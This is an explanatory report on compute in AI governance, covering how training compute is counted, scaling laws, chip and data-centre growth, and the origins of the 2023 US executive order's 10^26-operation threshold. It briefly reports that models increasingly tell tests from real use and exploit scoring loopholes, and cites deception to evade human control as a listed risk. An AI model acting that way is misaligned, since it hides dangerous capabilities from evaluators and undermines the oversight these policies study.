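# Compute as a lever for AI policy: training thresholds, chip controls and limits on computing power

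## What compute is, how it is counted, and why policy can act on it

Compute means both the computing work that goes into training, testing and running artificial intelligence (AI) systems and the capacity to do that work. In practice, that capacity is specialised chips in large data centres. Governments act on both. A law may place duties on a developer because of the work that went into a model, and an export rule may keep chips from a buyer because of what the buyer could do with them. Sexton (2026) notes in *What Are Frontier AI Models?* that laws most often define a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, by how much compute was used to train it.

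### Units and stages

The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. A training run takes so many of them that people write the total as a power of ten, and 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures how fast a chip or a group of chips works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens the total to the distance a car has travelled, which would make FLOP/s the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give an example with Nvidia's A100 chip, which has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. One A100 running at top speed for a week does about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in the same time would take about 53,000 of them.

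Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same capacity. Counting chips alone can understate growth in capacity. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, a type of AI chip that Google designs, equivalent to 2 million H100s. Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs than in the previous quarter, but their total capacity doubled.

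A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens of text, and the training program adjusts the parameters after each batch. In post-training, developers train the model on examples of good answers. Many also use reinforcement learning, in which the training program scores the model's attempts at tasks and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Inference is running the finished model, for customers or inside the company.

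For years post-training used a tiny share of training compute, but that share has started to grow. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission that shares its main title with Heim and Koessler's paper, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) put one post-training step for Meta's largest Llama 3 model at about 1% of its pretraining compute. They cite a post-training share of about 20% for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and admit that they probably would not have predicted this a year earlier.

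### Two ways to count a training run

One method starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. The model first makes a prediction in a forward pass, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. A backward pass then takes about four more to work out how to change each parameter so that the prediction improves.

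Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is now far behind the frontier, but it is a useful example because Meta disclosed the numbers, which few developers do. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the model has 405 billion parameters and that Meta pretrained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) = 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta's own figure is 3.8 × 10^25, though the two may match only because Meta used the same formula. Erben and colleagues provide a better check by comparing the estimate with a fuller count that includes the extra work that long texts cause. That count gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, at 3.14 × 10^23, so the Llama run took about 120 times as much compute.

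The other method starts from the machines:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. Meta reports using 16,384 H100 chips at 400 trillion FLOP/s each, or 41% of peak, which is consistent with the H100 peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s that the European Commission (2025) uses in its examples. Together the chips did about 6.6 × 10^18 FLOP per second, so 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would take 5.8 million seconds, or 67 days. Rounding to 16,000 chips at 40% utilisation gives 70 days.

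This calculation solves the formula for time, so it checks whether Meta's numbers are consistent but is not an independent measurement of the run. The real run probably took somewhat longer than the formula suggests, because Meta's table of training configurations includes one with only 8,192 chips, and the stage that taught the model to handle long texts ran at a slower 380 trillion FLOP/s per chip. Readers may also see a figure of 54 days for Llama 3. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) describes this as a period within pretraining, during which Meta logged 466 interruptions. At full pace, 54 days would have covered about four-fifths of the work.

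Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models with enough public information and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers choose either method, provided the estimate is accurate to within 30%. The average difference is about as wide as that margin, but legal thresholds tend to be a factor of ten apart, so an error of this size matters only for a training run close to one of them.

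Bigger mistakes come from using the wrong parameter count. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a fraction of the parameters, so the formulas should use only the active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026) lists Trinity Large, an open model with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, trained on 17 trillion tokens. Its training compute was about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give 4 × 10^25 FLOP, wrongly implying that it took more compute than Llama 3.1 405B.

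The machine-based count can also be wrong if it ignores number formats. A chip does roughly twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the peak speed in the formula has to match the format in use. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem for the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, because the model has to produce its attempts before it can learn from them. An extreme case is AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go program, which learned by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move, some five hundred times the roughly 10^11 FLOP needed to learn from that move. An estimate based on the text in the training set leaves out the compute used to produce attempts, which a count of chips and hours includes.

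Which compute to count is partly a choice. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pretraining, arguing that fine-tuning used little compute, that developers repeat it constantly, and that the research linking compute to performance is about pretraining. The European Commission instead asks developers to include, as a rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private training samples and keeps the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. Safety tests and failed experiments do not count, and neither does training a larger "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learns from. After DeepSeek's 20%, the argument that post-training is too small to count looks weaker than it did in 2024. Heim also co-wrote the 2025 study, which recommends counting all computation that directly updates the final model's parameters.

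Inference needs only the forward pass, which takes two operations per parameter per token. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 8 × 10^11 FLOP per generated token, a tiny fraction of the compute used in training. Training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model's total inference compute equals its pretraining compute once it has processed three times as many tokens as it was pretrained on, or about 47 trillion for Llama 3.1 405B. A popular service can process many times that number. Laws that cover only training therefore leave out a large part of the world's AI computing.

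### What compute predicts

Regulators care about a count of arithmetic steps because it goes along with what a model can do. The relationship is tightest for loss, a score of how badly a model predicts text. Lower is better. Kaplan and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls along a regular curve as models, data and compute grow. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the simplest form of such a scaling law:

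L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here C is compute, L∞ is a floor that more compute cannot lower, and researchers fit A and α to their measurements. In language models α is small. If α were 0.05, for example, ten times the compute would remove about 11% of the loss above the floor, and the next tenfold increase would remove 11% of what was left. So the loss falls steadily as compute grows, but lowering it is very expensive. The curve is fitted to experiments over a limited range, its slope differs between settings, and it is not guaranteed to hold beyond that range.

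Meta still relied on this kind of extrapolation to choose the size of its largest model. It first trained small models using between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, then extended the fitted line to nearly 4,000 times more compute. This gave a recommended size of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion training tokens, and the model Meta built was very close to that. Meta's forecast of the model's score on ARC Challenge, a test of school science questions, was only slightly too low.

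Compute alone does not determine even a model's loss. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Their model Chinchilla used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter as many parameters (70 billion) and was trained on four times as much data. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests, although a law that counts FLOP would have treated the two alike.

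The rule of thumb from this work is about 20 training tokens per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. Developers who expect many users often train a small model on far more tokens than this. Qwen3-8B, for example, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens according to *UberWeb*, or about 4,500 tokens per parameter.

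Particular abilities are harder to predict than loss. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped. Researchers call such abilities emergent. Critics reply that the jump comes from all-or-nothing marking, in which one wrong digit fails the whole sum, so a model can improve for a long time before its score rises. They may well be right, but officials would still struggle to predict how much compute will produce a model that can carry out a working cyberattack, because an attack that almost works still fails.

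Two further factors weaken the link between compute and capability. First, scaling laws compare models with the same design and training data, as *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) points out, while rival developers' models differ in both. Second, post-training that uses little compute can greatly change a particular skill. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a school mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% with about 2% more compute. In their view, compute gives some indication of average performance across many tasks but is an unreliable guide to performance on any single one.

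Heim and Koessler argue that compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Each correlation is imperfect, so compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. They defend it as a first filter for picking out models to examine more closely, largely on practical grounds. A developer can estimate the compute of a run before it begins, when there is no model to test, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the design or the data. The cost of a run also rises in proportion to its compute, so most small companies and university groups stay below a high threshold. Better measures of danger, especially direct tests of what a model can do, come later and cost more to apply. Improvements in algorithmic efficiency let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which makes any fixed threshold less effective over time.

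### Four properties that make compute governable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that four properties also make compute easier to act on than the other ingredients of AI. Its nineteen authors came from universities, research institutes and OpenAI.

Compute is **detectable** because a large cluster, a group of chips networked to work on one task, needs a lot of power and a building to house it. By one estimate, 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and the building needs permits and a grid connection. Satellites can see most such sites. But an owner could put a cluster underground or inside another factory, and nobody can tell from a picture of a data centre whether a model is being trained there.

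Compute is **excludable**, meaning that whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them. A manufacturer can refuse a sale, and a cloud company can cut off a customer. A chip running one person's calculation is also unavailable for another's. Data and algorithms are harder to control because once someone publishes them, anyone can copy them for almost nothing, and withdrawing the original changes little. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. A trained model is also a file that thieves can copy.

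Compute is **quantifiable**. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, whereas nobody has a good unit for the talent of a research team. This measures only how much work the chips could do. Based on the Llama figures, a hall with 16,384 H100s can do about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in a month and would need almost six months to reach 10^26, the threshold in California's and New York's AI safety laws. Only usage records can show whether those months went into one model or fifty.

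The **supply of compute is also concentrated**. A handful of companies dominate the design and manufacture of advanced chips, so a government that can regulate those companies can regulate most of the supply.

Sastry and colleagues rate each ingredient, and the finished model, on all four:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
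| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These judgements come from people who favour looking at compute, and readers could disagree with individual cells. The broad contrast between a physical good and a copyable one is hard to dispute, but it holds only for computing on an industrial scale. A small specialised model can be dangerous without needing a noticeably large cluster, and large training runs will be harder to detect if developers learn to spread them over many modest sites. The people who made these judgements advise governments to leave small-scale computing alone, for reasons of both privacy and practicality.

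### Seeing, steering and limiting

A government can do three rather different things with this lever. Sastry and colleagues call them visibility, allocation and enforcement.

Visibility means finding out who is building what, without stopping anyone from training a model. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required American companies to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations and to report large clusters. Cloud companies can help by identifying customers who rent a lot of computing capacity.

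Allocation means influencing who gets chips. Export controls deny them to some buyers, while public computing programmes in the United States and Britain subsidise access for academics who could not otherwise afford it. Allocation can also include changing the overall pace of AI progress, since a government that shifts the supply of compute can speed up or slow down the whole field.

Enforcement means limiting what developers may do and ensuring that they comply. The simplest example is a legal ceiling on the size of a training run. The paper also explores technical limits, such as chips with networking restricted so that owners could not join them into a large cluster, or hardware that starts a big run only after several parties have agreed. Most of these were still proposals in 2024, some of which needed basic research, and the paper's authors disagreed about which would be desirable.

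The categories overlap, because a government that withholds chips from a company for breaking a rule is both steering and enforcing. Mistakes do more harm in some categories than in others. If a reporting threshold catches a harmless model, its developer has some extra paperwork. A ceiling can block useful work if it is too low or let a dangerous model through if it is too high. Heim and Koessler conclude that a measure as crude as compute should trigger light duties, and that heavier ones should wait for better evidence about the model itself. Strict limits also depend on visibility, because courts cannot punish a developer for a training run that nobody has reported or detected.

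## How governments argue from the growth of compute

Governments first made an official case for keeping track of compute around the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. They have since updated it in a series of international reports. They argue that the inputs to AI are growing so quickly that governments risk making decisions with an outdated picture of what the technology can do.

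### The official documents

The series began with *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper that the UK government published about a week before the summit. The paper reported that the compute used in training had grown 55-million-fold in a decade, or roughly sixfold every year, as developers spent far more money on it and chips improved. It also cited reports that the chip manufacturer TSMC was expanding its production of AI chips, which suggested that growth would continue. The government introduced the paper with the line "A shared understanding of the risks is essential" and added that the paper did not represent its policy.

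At the summit, governments agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of AI risks and to keep "sustaining that understanding as capabilities continue to increase", in a passage quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. They also agreed to support an international research network that would give policymakers the best available science. The passage refers to capabilities, and compute is introduced in the scientific report that the same governments initiated.

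Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs that report. A preliminary version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), gave yearly growth rates for leading models of about 4 times for training compute, 2.5 times for training data, and 1.5 to 3 times for algorithmic efficiency. Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues published the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in January 2025. By October they thought a yearly report was too slow and published the first Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). They explained why in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, were a recent development in January, and millions of people were using them every day by October.

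The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition, states that developers "are betting that computing power will remain important" and have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of data-centre investment. It adds that developers now also improve results by giving models more compute at inference. In a foreword, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, calls for "an up-to-date, shared understanding of AI capabilities". The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of the institute's own tests, states nearly the same aim.

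### The argument in steps

The documents never set the argument out formally, but it runs roughly like this:

1. The inputs to AI, above all compute, are growing very fast.
2. More inputs produce more capable models.
3. Governments can foresee the growth of inputs some years ahead.
4. Tests of AI systems, and the laws that might rely on them, develop more slowly.
5. Governments therefore need a common picture of the risks and have to keep updating it.

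Using the word "common" requires a separate justification, which the UK government gave in 2023. It argued that a company may develop a system in one country that people use in another. It also argued that companies racing each other may spend too little on safety, because the rest of society would bear much of the harm.

### How fast the inputs are growing

The most useful public data are in *Trends in AI*, a set of charts that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (Epoch AI's range is fourfold to sixfold), doubling roughly every five months. These data are not fully independent of the official documents, since British officials used the group's charts in 2023 and one of its researchers helped write the 2026 report.

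Comparing two models gives a rough check on the growth rate. Training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, the most of any training run known to Epoch AI when it summarised its findings. That is 1,600 times as much compute as OpenAI used for GPT-3 about five years earlier, or growth of a little over fourfold a year.

Some secondary sites give a far higher rate, such as the "44x annual compute growth" that Tech Jacks Solutions attributes to Epoch's tracking. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives 4.4 times a year since 2010, so the higher figure is probably missing a decimal point. Growth of 44-fold a year would multiply compute by 165 million in five years, whereas compute has actually grown by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020.

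Epoch AI has also split the growth since 2018 into its sources:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| More chips in each training run | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× |
| Longer training runs | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× |

The three rates multiply to about 3.6-fold growth a year. The directly measured figure is 4.2-fold, and the two differ because the researchers do not know all three numbers for every model. Extra chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for about a third and faster chips for the rest. Utilisation may also have risen by about 10% a year, but the researchers left it out because that estimate is based on only 22 models.

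The growth figures here include no separate rate for lower-precision arithmetic, because Epoch AI looks up each chip's speed in the number format the developer used for training. A switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers therefore shows up as a faster chip. The gains are large but come in jumps. Epoch AI found that, compared with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, chips are on average about 11 times faster with 16-bit numbers on circuits built for AI, and about 13 times faster with 8-bit whole numbers. Developers have been slow to adopt each new format, according to Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles*. The number of bits left to remove is also limited.

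The total stock of chips is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, and that the stock had tripled in a year. Perhaps 12 to 16 million were in operation, since installing chips takes time. The capacity sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023, but Epoch AI puts the rate since 2024 at about 2.5-fold. But chip counts miss some of the growth in what the hardware can do. Epoch AI found that in one recent year, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

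Computing capacity at the largest single site has grown at a similar speed. According to Epoch AI, it has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. In September 2024 the largest data centre was Colossus 1 in Memphis, with capacity equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. Its successor, Colossus 2, now has the equivalent of about 1.5 million, some fourteen times as much as the Chinese company Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. The trend is based on only ten record-setting observations, and allowing for errors in the estimates gives growth rates from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year.

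At the speed per chip that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B, 1.5 million H100s could do 10^26 FLOP in about two days, compared with about six months for Meta's cluster. A training run would take longer if the operator divided the data centre among several clusters and many jobs.

Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30%. Adding the frontier laboratories of Google and Meta probably still leaves the total below half. The rest serves smaller developers, open-weight models, image and video generators, and recommendation systems such as Instagram's. OpenAI's capacity grew faster than the world's, from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later. Ownership is more concentrated than use. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft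 and Oracle) held about 71% of the total in late 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

All this makes the growth of capacity hard to doubt. The growth of training compute is less certain, because analysts can see data centres but have to rely on developers for details of training runs. Epoch AI acknowledges that it has limited data on closed models after early 2025. Even the figure for Grok 4 is a midpoint between high and low guesses about how much reinforcement learning xAI did.

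The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* forecast that, if trends continued, some models would use 40 to 100 times as much training compute by the end of 2026 as the largest models of 2023. Outside estimates for those 2023 models range from about 2 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the forecast implies at least 8 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 used less than that. A developer may have since passed that level without disclosing it, or the trend may have slowed.

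### Whether capabilities have followed

Scaling laws tie compute closely to loss, but governments care about what models can do. Epoch AI measures this with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. GPT-4 scored about 126 on it in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025.

The researchers took the best score at each date from 149 models released over four years and fitted a line that could bend once. The best fit bends in April 2024, when the rise in the top score goes from about 8 points a year to about 15. The speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the bend could fall between March 2023 and August 2024. The researchers compared the bent line only with a straight one, so they cannot rule out a smooth curve that had been steepening all along. A second measure, which the evaluation group METR bases on the length of the tasks that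 AI systems can complete, shows a smaller acceleration of 40% in October 2024.

Faster progress is a good reason to update official assessments more often. But it fits poorly with the claim that capability follows compute, because Epoch AI models training compute as growing at one steady rate over the same years, and growth in new chip capacity had already slowed from its 2023 peak. The researchers note that the acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. Better methods can also outweigh a large difference in compute. In Epoch's data, Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model from November 2025, scores 17 points above Llama 3.1 405B with about a ninth of the training compute.

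The UK government anticipated some of this in 2023, when it warned that nobody could reliably predict "which specific new capabilities" more compute and data would bring, and that many people could cheaply improve a model once they had access to it. More compute tends to produce more capable models, but an official who watched only training compute would probably have missed the acceleration of 2024.

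### How far ahead the growth is visible

Governments get some warning of new capacity because a data centre that draws a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Around the end of that year, a site in Cedar Rapids should reach about 3.5 million H100-equivalents and Meta's Hyperion about 3.7 million. Its researchers consider delays more likely than early completion.

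To predict further ahead, forecasters mostly extend past trends. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* recommends growth of four- to fivefold a year as a starting point, before accounting for several bottlenecks.

Training time may be the first limit developers reach. Better chips and methods keep appearing during a long training run, so beyond some length a developer would do better to start later and train for less time. Epoch AI puts that length at about nine months. Its best guess is that leading runs will reach it in May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer and the other two rates in the table held, training compute would grow about 2.4-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster.

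More chips need more electricity. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Power capacity has grown more slowly than computing capacity because newer chips do more computation per watt. An earlier study by Epoch AI found that the power needs of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every year. If that trend continued, the largest would need 9 gigawatts by 2030.

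Developers can ease local power shortages by spreading a training run over several regions. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that a network of sites across the United States could draw 2 to 45 gigawatts, enough for training runs of 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP. If training compute grew fivefold each year from Grok 4's level, it would reach about 3 × 10^30 FLOP by the end of 2030, slightly above that range. Developers who wanted more power would have to pay for new power stations and plan three to five years ahead.

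The same study found that manufacturers could probably supply about 100 million H100-equivalents, five times the total sold by the end of 2025. The shortages so far have been in particular parts. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory and the processor into one unit, rather than the supply of processors themselves.

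Money may prove the hardest limit on the growth of compute. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, and Epoch AI expected total spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. In June 2026 it projected that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. These companies can borrow, however, and an August case study of Anthropic concluded that a lack of finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for frontier developers.

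For a few years, the leading companies can also grow by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that together start with 20% of global compute and grow a third faster than the total. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, they could grow only about as fast as global supply, and keeping up fourfold growth would require investment to more than double every year. The researchers think this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. Even if investment stopped rising, companies would still add chips each year and the chips would still improve, so progress would not suddenly stop.

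Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that by 2030 progress will slow because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically because AI systems have begun to speed up AI research. Governments can therefore foresee computing capacity fairly well for about two years, which helps an agency that has to hire and train people to test models but is less useful for a statute that may stay in force for ten years.

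### Why testing and law lag behind

In 2023 the UK government called safety testing "ad-hoc" and found no established standards for it. Standards bodies were at an early stage, and governments had little capacity to check models themselves. That has improved. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since November 2023, and twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

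The tests have become harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the scoring, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release. Most risk management was still voluntary in early 2026, although a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law. If training compute grew fivefold a year, a law that took three years to draft, pass and bring into force would first apply to training runs 125 times as large as those when drafting began.

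### From growth to policy

One objection is that growth in inputs such as computing power does not show that AI is dangerous. Investment in data centres could rise just as fast if most of the chips were used to choose advertisements, as many already are. A model's danger depends on what it can do, who can use it and which safeguards work. The UK government noted in 2023 that some experts think some of the risks are overstated.

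The growth of compute does not favour any particular policy either, and governments could cite the same growth charts to argue for opposite ones. In another foreword to the 2026 report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw ties AI safety to inclusion and calls for "fair access to compute and data". A government concerned mainly with fair access would pay for more computing, while one that worried most about losing control of AI might cap it.

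Defenders of the official documents can reply that the demands in them are very modest. In *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, the UK government said the summit's aim was a shared understanding of the risks "which can then inform how nations manage them". Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

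Monitoring is a reasonable response to that dilemma, and the growth of compute is enough to justify it. It imposes little burden compared with a ban, a government can drop it if the risks turn out to be small, and it produces evidence that any stronger measure would require. To justify a restriction, a government would also have to show that models beyond some point are dangerous and that the restriction would prevent more harm than it caused. The growth of compute cannot settle either question. The same test applies to proposals for a binding global framework.

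Outside researchers can count chips and data centres, but they can no longer see much of what the leading developers do with them. A government that wants current information about training runs may therefore need a law requiring developers to report them, with a rule for deciding which developers must report.

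## The 2023 US executive order and the first compute threshold

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. Among other things, it required companies developing the largest AI models to report to the federal government, and it identified those companies by the number of operations used to train their models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls this "the first living example of a compute threshold". The order lasted less than fifteen months, but state law still uses its main threshold of 10^26 operations.

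### What companies had to report

The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". This meant a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws for cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, explained in CNAS's annotated copy of the order, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), that this was because someone with access to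 a model can often train its safeguards away for a few hundred dollars.

Nobody could apply that definition to a model that did not exist yet. The order therefore told the Secretary to set technical conditions and update them regularly. Until then, three interim thresholds applied:

- more than 10^26 operations to train a model;
- more than 10^23 operations to train a model mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA;
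- a top speed of 10^20 operations per second for a cluster in a single data centre, with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second.

Developers had to describe the training they were doing or planning and how they protected it from attack. They also had to report who held the finished model's parameters, how those parameters were secured, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for ways to make a model cause harm. Owners of large clusters had to report each cluster's location and capacity.

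The order counted "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer could not avoid the threshold by switching to whole-number arithmetic. Some news reports, including ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, described 10^26 as a number of operations per second, which would have been a million times the order's own threshold for clusters.

The cluster threshold was high for its time. Tim Fist, also of CNAS, calculated that reaching it would take about 50,000 of the best chips then available, roughly three times the capacity OpenAI had probably used for GPT-4. At 30% utilisation, those chips could do 10^26 operations in about 40 days. Fist's figure implies 2 × 10^15 operations per second for each chip, about what an H100 reaches with 8-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, reaching the threshold would take about 100,000 H100s, the size of the world's largest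 AI data centre a year later. The order included the networking condition because chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly, so poorly connected chips are of little use for training a large model.

Once a company had reported, it did not need permission to continue. Scharre pointed out that the order did not address what would happen if the government found a company's safety measures inadequate.

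### The legal basis

Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so the administration had to rely on older laws. It required the reports under the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law that lets the president influence industry for national defence. The act includes a power to demand information from companies, in part to study whether American industry can support the military.

The Commerce Department explained its reasoning in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). Manufacturers were already using AI in aircraft, missile launchers and signals intelligence, so the government needed to know which companies were building the most capable models and whether those models were reliable and secure. It wanted the results of model tests related to biological weapons to decide whether the defence industry needed investment to counter such threats. This is a roundabout way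 to justify what was largely a safety measure, though it fits the wording of the act.

Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Air Force and the Army, said in TIME's *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (2023) that using the act to require disclosure was "very aggressive" and could be challenged in court. He did not expect a challenge, because almost all the companies concerned were already cooperating voluntarily. The government would have had a weaker legal basis for acting against a developer whose model seemed unsafe, and experts disagreed about whether it would try. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology called the consequences of a failed test "totally unclear", while Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation expected officials to block the model or even order its deletion.

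### Where 10^26 came from

The number appears in an appendix to Anderljung and colleagues' *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), but only as an example, without a definite recommendation. The paper says that a regulator could treat any broadly capable model above some amount of training compute, "for example" 10^26 FLOP, as potentially dangerous. The appendix also suggests exempting models below the same number to reassure small and academic developers, and a footnote estimates that a run of that size would cost around $100 million or more in compute.

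On 19 September 2023, six weeks before Biden signed the order, Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, suggested to the Senate security requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, "several times larger than any AI system made before" (*Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott, 2023). Alstott also wanted owners of large clusters to report them.

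RAND seems to have been directly involved in drafting the order. Senator Ted Cruz, who opposed the order, demanded details in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). The letter cites Politico's reporting that Alstott and others at RAND gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the section containing the thresholds. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz also wrote that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations, which is an overstatement. Alstott had proposed independent safety reviews that could hold back a model's release, and the order contained no such power. Alstott's example of a reportable cluster, one with more than 10,000 advanced chips, was also much smaller than the clusters the order covered.

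Explaining the choice of level, one official told reporters that, as far as they knew, the threshold would "not catch any system currently on the market", according to CIO Dive. Scharre, who attended a briefing, understood that it would probably catch the next generation. According to leaked information, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. At the time, estimates of how long training compute took to double ranged from six to ten months. At those rates, counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, training compute would have reached five times GPT-4's level between May 2024 and February 2025.

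So the 10^26 threshold was set relative to the frontier of 2023. None of these accounts links it to a test in which models became dangerous at that level of training compute, and Anderljung and colleagues thought that no broadly capable model had yet shown sufficiently dangerous capabilities. A threshold chosen this way can work well enough for getting early notice of new models, but it gives much less support to a rule that treats models below it as safe and models above it as unsafe.

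### The survey and the proposed reporting rule

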